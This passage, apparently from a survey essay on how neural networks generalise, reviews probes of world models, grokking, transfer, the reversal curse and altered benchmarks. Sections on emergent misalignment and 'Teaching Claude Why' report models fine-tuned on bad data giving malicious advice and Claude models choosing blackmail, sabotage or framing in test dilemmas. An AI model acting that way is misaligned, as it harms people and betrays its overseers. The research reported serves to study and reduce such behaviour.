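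Yet the transformer's earlier training helped with other new tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. The kinds of network that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks, but the probe failed to detect much of what the transformer had carried over from its earlier training.

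Part of the explanation may be that predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces of the wrong colour on some squares, but the mistaken board allowed the same moves as the real one.

A more general objection is that fine-tuning changes the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed. They trained only a linear readout, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the original training range, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for full fine-tuning. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made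 the force much easier to extract.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew its star masses from a range of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

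Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the next state badly, and linear readouts of the energy were off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, probably because the networks learned the task during fine-tuning.

The readout from the orbit network did not recover Newton's law exactly. The best formula contained a 1/r² term plus another term that depended on distance and the star's mass. So the original network encoded a good deal of information about force, but there is no evidence that it encoded the full law.

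### Kepler's method and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate symbol. The network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and learned this only roughly. A linear readout from its learned representations of the symbols explained 86% of the variation in position, which is a poor basis for calculating 1/r².

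Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network received. Over short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

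The networks' internal activity matched this difference. With two positions, a linear readout explained about 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's measurements. With 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for force and 99.8% for the ellipse. All the stars had the same mass, which made the force easier to work out than in the original experiment.

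The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Ordinary training for accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. An ellipse is a real rule that holds for new planets, so a network that uses it is doing more than recalling similar orbits. But the rule would fail for a planet that passed close to a second star. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network using forces would do better on unfamiliar cases like this, but this is speculation.

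### Having a map and using it

A linear readout shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They started with a perfect model of the cart and added errors only to its predictions of what would happen next. Readouts of the current state remained perfect, but the planner that relied on the predictions did worse as the errors grew.

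Changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect gives stronger evidence. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this with a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa and other colleagues had earlier reconstructed a map from the routes the transformer produced. The map contained many impossible streets, so they concluded that the transformer was far from having learned the real map.

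Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the same network. When they changed its internal record of the taxi's position to a junction next to the destination, the network usually chose the move that leads from that junction to the destination. They also inserted the internal pattern for one junction and fed in a move. For 77% of streets, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next junction.

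The network made mistakes mainly because it lost track of its position. In training, routes started nine moves from the destination, but in the test the typical distance was 32. On long routes that were still far from their destination, the signal for the current junction weakened and signals for other junctions interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal moves much less likely. The network had therefore learned the structure of the streets but could not use it reliably out of distribution. This result fits neither account well, because under the structure account a learned rule should carry over, and the coverage account gives no reason to expect a general map at all.

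### Adding with waves

Small networks are easier to analyse fully. One of the best-understood is the network that learned modular addition by turning numbers into rotations. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its method in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network adds numbers from 0 to 112, and sums start again from 0 when they reach 113.

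To add a and b, the network gives every possible answer c a score built from several waves:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is the number of complete cycles the wave makes over the 113 numbers. At the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every wave is at its peak of 1. At wrong answers, the waves partly cancel.

In a smaller version, suppose sums return to 0 at 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2, and the network uses two waves, with k = 1 and k = 2.

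| Possible answer | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with the first wave alone and by 1.60 with both. The extra waves matter more with 113 numbers, because any single wave then gives some wrong answers a score of about 0.998. The network uses five main waves, and the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from wave to wave.

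The network gets these values by multiplication. Its first layer converts each number into sines and cosines, and later layers combine them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five main waves from the calculation, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

They also explained the sudden late rise in test accuracy, known as grokking. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built up a general method based on the waves while the memorised answers were still in place. Test accuracy jumped only when the penalty on large weights had cleared most of the memorised answers away.

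However, the held-out sums were a weak out-of-distribution test because only the pairings were new, as in SCAN's random split. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so each number came first in about 34 training pairs and second in about 34. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same sums.

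### Reversing the roles of words

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a test with a clearer shift. Each problem gives one complete pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the first two words of another. The network must continue the second pattern in the same way. (The "words" were arbitrary symbols.)

- ABA: "cat dog cat, sun moon" → "sun"
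- ABB: "cat dog dog, sun moon" → "moon"

In the most extreme version of training, half the words appeared only in role A and half only in role B. For example, "cat" and "sun" might appear only in role A, and "dog" and "moon" only in role B. The network could then use a shortcut, copying the fourth word if the third was a role A word and the fifth word otherwise. It would get every training problem right without comparing the third word with the first two.

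At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two groups. For example, a problem might be "dog cat dog, moon sun", which follows ABA and should end in "moon". The shortcut treats "dog" as a B word and gives "sun". The shortcut and the real rule give the same answer on every training problem but different answers on every reversed one, so the test shows which one the network uses.

Networks trained on fully separated roles failed the reversed problems when the vocabulary had 100 words, but did well when it was much larger. The same happened in a simpler type of network without the attention mechanism that transformers use to compare words, and its accuracy on reversed problems was perfect with 10,000 words. One plausible reason is that the shortcut requires the network to learn each word's role separately, which becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same.

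Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside transformers trained without fixed roles. They replaced the internal pattern for ABA with the one for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to match. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the answer changed 0% of the time with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure for 100 words to 95%. The networks with small vocabularies also switched to the rule if training continued long enough, much as in grokking.

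The reversed problems are good evidence for the structure account because none of the words appeared in their new roles in the training data. But this evidence covers only very simple patterns, and large vocabularies don't guarantee that language models learn the right rule for more complicated tasks.

### When predicting nothing looks like success

Scores can also make a network look robust when it has learned little that applies beyond its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026) trained several kinds of network on the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet as a collection of smaller magnets called spins, some of which are linked and influence each other. The networks received a record of how 12 spins changed over time and had to work out which pairs were linked.

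Twelve spins form 66 pairs, of which 25 had links. A program that always outputs "no link" therefore gets 41 of the 66 pairs right, or 62.1%.

Zhu and colleagues trained the networks on up to 50 arrangements of links and tested them on new arrangements. A three-layer convolutional network improved from about 56% with ten training arrangements to about 61% with 50. This looks like the benefit of variety found in other experiments, but always answering "no link" would have scored higher than 61%.

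As the number of training arrangements increased, the average number of links the same network predicted in familiar arrangements fell from about 18 to about 3. Its average score on new arrangements was 61%. If it also predicted three links in each of those, placing the links at random would give the same average score.

The network also appeared stable when Zhu and colleagues changed the temperature. At the lowest temperature, it scored about 63%, while a transformer scored about 75%, down from about 90% at the training temperature. But a network that predicts only three links scores 58% if all three are wrong and 67% if all three are right, so its accuracy could hardly change with temperature.

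The transformer continued to predict roughly 20 links, but it put more of them in the wrong places as the temperature moved away from the one used in training. At high temperatures it did worse than the convolutional network, and all the networks fell below 62.1%. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because the links' influence on the spins shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/temperature, so even a network with the right rule would have had little evidence of where the links were.

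In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 33 links, so that always answering "no link" would score only 50%. Several networks predicted about the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures, but their accuracy still fell as conditions became less like those in training.

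## What fine-tuning carries over to other tasks

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to find out what those networks had already learned. Other researchers measure how much pretraining helps with a new task, and how much fine-tuning on one task changes a model's behaviour on others.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much pretraining on English text helps a transformer predict Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and pretrained others on text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then calculated the "effective data transferred", which is the extra Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to match the pretrained one.

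When Python data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and N is roughly the number of weights. For transfer from text to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives the effective data transferred as 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received in fine-tuning. The paper's graph shows a ratio nearer 1,000 for this model, so the formula is only a rough guide to single cases. With ten times as much Python, the effective data transferred grows by only half, and the ratio falls to about 72.

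Hernandez and colleagues also tried replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages. For the same model and the same amount of Python, the formula gives about 545 million characters, nearly four times the figure for English text alone. This fits the coverage account, since other programming languages are more like Python than English is. But English text alone also helped a great deal, despite looking very different from code.

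Stray Python in the "English" data could explain the apparent transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. The researchers therefore added that much Python to the text. If stray Python had already made up 0.3% of the data, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The check isn't conclusive, because it also implies that Python mixed into text helps as much as about 3.5 times that amount of Python used alone. Stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text could then explain the whole effect.

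More pretraining may not always be able to replace data from the new task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula in which the error after fine-tuning is

(A/p^a + G)/f^b + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and the other letters are constants. As p grows, A/p^a shrinks towards zero, but G remains. G is the "transfer gap" between the two kinds of data. If it is large, only more fine-tuning data will help much.

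### When pretraining hurts

Earlier training can also leave a network worse at a new task than one trained from scratch, which is called negative transfer. Hernandez and colleagues found this in their smallest models when Python data was plentiful. They suggest that pretraining had "ossified" the weights, so the models could no longer adapt fully.

Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, traced a case of negative transfer to its cause. They pretrained small networks on 22,000 simulated universes in which neutrinos, a very light kind of particle, have no mass. Each network estimated five properties of a universe from a summary of how its matter was spread out. One of these properties, σ₈, measures how strongly matter clumps together. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on universes in which neutrinos do have mass, and added that mass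 as a sixth property to estimate.

With a standard summary of the matter distribution, pretraining cut the number of new simulations needed for a given overall error almost tenfold. With a summary more sensitive to σ₈ and neutrino mass, pretraining still reduced the overall error but made the estimates of those two quantities worse.

σ₈ and neutrino mass affect the data in similar ways. Neutrinos had no mass in the pretraining simulations, so the networks could use all such effects to estimate σ₈. This shortcut no longer worked in the new simulations, and the networks had to unlearn it. Freezing the pretrained weights and training only a new output stage made even the overall error worse than without pretraining, at least when new simulations were plentiful. The old and new simulations were very alike, so similarity to earlier training data is a poor guide to transfer when the same pattern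 can have a new cause.

### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Pretraining can also give a network useful features that fine-tuning then spoils. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted pretrained image networks, including CLIP, to a new task either by full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, or by freezing the network and training only a linear readout of its features. They tested both methods on ten distribution shifts, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

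| Method | Average accuracy before the shift | Average accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear readout first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can do harm. Suppose the right answer is always 2(x₁ + x₂), and the network learned to compute x₁ + x₂ in pretraining, so it only has to learn to multiply by 2. But x₂ happens to be 0 in all the fine-tuning data.

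If we train only the multiplier, starting from 0, it reaches 2 and the network gives the right answer for every input. If we train all the weights together, the weight on x₁ grows along with the multiplier. Training stops when their product is 2, with the weight at about 1.6 and the multiplier at about 1.25. The weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ is always 0 in training and so its weight doesn't affect the error (as in Marcus's copying network). The network now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right for every training case but wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. Training the multiplier first avoids the problem, because it leaves no error to change the other weights.

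In real networks the distortion is less one-sided. On one set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar kinds of image only about 13% more than those of shifted ones. The main result is still fairly robust. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training only the readout.

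Full fine-tuning did better when the test images closely resembled the fine-tuning images, and when the pretrained features were poor. Good features may be the result of pretraining on images like those in the shifted tests. Still, a low score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the pretrained network lacked the features it needed.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

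Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and added controls. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then asked the models 44 other questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

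In every field, fine-tuning on wrong answers made the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. So neither the subject nor fine-tuning alone was the cause. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misalignment doesn't come just from fine-tuning removing that training.

Later studies found substantial rates of misalignment in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of questions outside their training subject. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on wrong advice raised Olmo 3's rate from under 5% to over 40%. We can't compare such figures directly, because each study uses its own threshold for misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*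 counts any answer that scores below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) requires an alignment score below 30 and a coherence score above 50, and excludes refusals.

Similarity to the training data still matters. After training on wrong career advice, Olmo 3 was generally most misaligned on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to that advice. It was misaligned less often on questions about its worldview. The rest of the fine-tuning data seems to matter too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on a mix of half harmful advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers.

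### Why the effects spread

Insecure code fits at least two rules, "write flawed code when asked for code" and "act like someone who means harm". The fine-tuning data fits both equally well, just as even numbers fit both of Marcus's copying rules. Here the inductive bias that favours one rule over the other comes largely from pretraining.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of this inside GPT-4o. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, and found one they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original model, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, malicious answers became much rarer. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, which suggests that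 the persona was already in the model and easy to bring out. It was also easy to suppress, since training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

The same kind of spread occurs without any harmful data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then responded like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too, which Betley and colleagues call "weird generalization". The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can depend heavily on what other data accompanies the old names.

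In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model's views on topics far from economics shifted in the same direction as the answers. Fine-tuning on questions about music had similar effects, for example when the answers showed a liking for country music.

These results are hard to explain by coverage in the fine-tuning data alone, because a list of bird names doesn't resemble questions about other subjects. But the pretraining data surely included many old books, political arguments and villains. On the coverage account, fine-tuning only selects a kind of author found in that data, and the model then writes as such authors do. The structure account better explains why one internal feature controls so many different answers, but the results don't show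 that the model can behave in ways its pretraining data didn't cover.

Wide transfer can also include effects that the trainers did not want. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time, by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompting, and measured the effect on the other 23. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target. Some of this movement was unrelated to the target, because the models tended to change in certain ways whichever trait the researchers raised. But some side effects were specific to the target trait and unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

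The side effects of fine-tuning are similar across models but hard to predict in advance. Hunter and colleagues scored predictions by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Side effects in one model predicted those in another with a score of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 0.35 when it forecast them from a description of the experiment.

### Facts that work in only one direction

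Fine-tuning can also have surprisingly narrow effects. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", so pretraining could not have supplied the answers. The training data gave each test fact in only one order, in 30 different wordings.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
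|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model that had learned "name, then description" never produced the right name when given the description, although names are easier to get exactly right than descriptions. It gave the right name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one. Larger models did no better, and training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

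However, models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can apply the rule, but not to facts they learned in training.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data gave these facts in each order.

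The results on invented facts are strong evidence for the coverage account. The reversed fact follows from the original by simple logic, but accuracy falls from as high as 96.7% on the original to almost zero on the reversed fact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure in a simplified one-layer transformer. They prove that training this network on "Alice's husband is Bob" leaves it no more likely to answer "Alice" than any other candidate when asked who Bob's wife is, because the weights that lead from Alice to Bob are separate from those that lead from Bob to Alice.

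Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because many facts appear only rarely in the text. They reduced it by also training models on reversed text, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, scored near 0% on four reversal tests. Models trained to fill in hidden words did much better. With a version of this method, Gemma 3, a small Google model, scored 45% on invented celebrities. It scored 0% when training never required it to predict the name that answers the reversed question.

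Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal activity for a fact and for its reverse differed about as much as it did for two unrelated facts, or for two different facts about the same person. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for linear connections between the two directions, so they may have missed a more complicated one.

Ma and colleagues dispute that the reversal curse is a basic limit of next-word prediction. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no new information about who is married to whom. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. This may be compatible with the results of Coda-Forno and colleagues, because the extra statements also require the model to produce Alice's name. But the model never trained on the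 reversed facts, so training on each fact in both directions is not strictly necessary.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the terms in a true statement doesn't always give another true statement. "Every cat is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a cat, so a model that swapped terms by default would make a different mistake.

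Fine-tuning a model on old bird names can change its whole manner, but teaching it that A is married to B doesn't teach it that B is married to A. One possible explanation is that a small change to a persona feature affects many answers, while a fact about one couple may depend on weights that are used for little else.

### Training models to behave well

Developers want good behaviour to carry over to new situations as widely as possible. They rely on this because they can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm.

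Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Their main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas in which it can reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and more data of that kind reduced it to about 1%.

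They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These are much less like the test, because the model doesn't face the dilemma itself or take any action. Yet 3 million tokens (words and word fragments) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like cases had improved the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere, much as contamination does.

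The subject of the conversations explains little of this improvement. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the advice without this rewriting only lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to be what carried over. This favours the structure account and resembles Judd's finding that boys who knew about refraction adjusted faster to a new depth.

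Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, had a similar effect. It cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Someone who holds the coverage account could reply that this material filled a gap in the training. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think that where safety training is thin, models fall back on patterns from pretraining, which include a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. They also found that more varied training situations helped.

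The tests cover a finite set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some kinds of data work better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways too. The researchers add that fully aligning the most advanced models will also require other methods, and that theirs may become less effective as models grow more capable.

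## Altered maths problems and unfamiliar programming languages

Researchers can also test generalisation without fine-tuning the model. They change a task it already does well, so that the same reasoning still works but a remembered answer doesn't. If the coverage account is right, the model should then tend to give the answer that was correct before the change.

### Sums in other number bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks altered in this way. In one, chess games began with the knights and bishops swapped. In another, the models added two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10.

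Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so "10" means eight, and we carry at eight instead of ten. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the example 14 + 57. In the right-hand column, 4 + 7 is eleven, which is one eight and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73. A model that ignored the change of base would answer 71.

A model might fail an altered task because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also checked its understanding by asking for the next number after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30. GPT-4 usually passed checks of this kind but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. However, some of the models' skill did carry over, since most models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and those that were better at the ordinary version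 of a task were usually better at the altered one too.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. But difficulty can't easily explain why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, since base 16 needs six extra digits. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity is the more likely reason. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap with base 10, but it remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16.

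An alteration can also add a step that the original task didn't need. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) discusses puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. If the alphabet is in an unusual order, finding the next letter means counting along a list. GPT-4 did this badly, but it solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could run code to do the counting.

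### School maths with changed details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test. Of the 25 models they tried, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered version. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation and conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

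Part of their evidence is that scores varied so much between versions. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Its score out of 100 then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points. (The gap will be smaller if some questions are reliably easier than others.) So we learn little from the variation except that the model makes mistakes, which we already knew from its average score.

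The lower scores on altered questions are harder to dismiss, because they occurred in many models. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be slightly easier to work with, every model would score higher on them, even without contamination. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the hardest also gives a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each added clause, though some decline is unavoidable because errors accumulate.

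The largest drops came from adding a detail that makes no difference to the answer.

| Plain problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|
| Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? |
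| 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 | Still 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Accuracy on problems with an irrelevant detail added fell for every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail.

The coverage account predicts this, since nearly every number in a school maths problem matters. But a person might also assume that a detail in a test question is there for a reason. Testing people on the same problems would show how much of the drop is due to misleading wording.

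The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on a much larger change, from familiar programming languages to very unfamiliar ones.

### Five unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems to solve in esoteric languages, which people create mostly as puzzles, experiments or jokes.

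- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the computer can move through it up, down, left or right.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions.
- A Shakespeare program looks like a play, and the characters' dialogue does the calculations.

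These languages are rare in public code but not absent. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 projects are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

They are also awkward to use. This Brainfuck program adds 3 and 4:

`+++>++++[-<+>]`

The program adds 1 to the first cell three times, moves right and adds 1 to the second cell four times. The part in square brackets then repeats until the second cell holds 0. Each time, it takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first, which ends up holding 7. To display "7", the program must add 48 to that cell before printing it, because computers store the character "7" as the number 55. A sum such as 12 needs two characters, and a cell can't hold a number above 255, so a program has to spread larger sums over several cells.

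The problems range from adding two integers to classic puzzles that need a more elaborate algorithm. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests. In Python and JavaScript, both familiar languages, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79.

Sharma and Chopra gave every model a manual for the esoteric languages and tried five conditions. In the first two, the model had the manual alone or with three example programs. In the other three, it could revise its program up to five times after receiving the test results, either by itself, with a second model as critic, or with separate planning and criticism stages. The models couldn't run programs themselves. The table gives the number of problems each model solved in its best condition.

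| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the solved problems were among the easiest 20. (These are revised figures. The project's website, EsoLang-Bench, gives earlier ones, with the best model at 3.8% overall and about 90% on Python.)

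In *EsoLang-Bench*, adding example programs to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra concluded in an abstract for the paper that such examples mainly activate what a model has already learned in training. Examples helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, which studied other languages. They raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which is derived from Python.

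In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, but many gave wrong answers, for example because they were off by one memory cell. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts weren't valid programs. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to how rare the languages are. But the models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace and less than a twentieth as many as Brainfuck. One reason may be that Befunge-98 has a built-in command for reading a whole number, which Brainfuck lacks.

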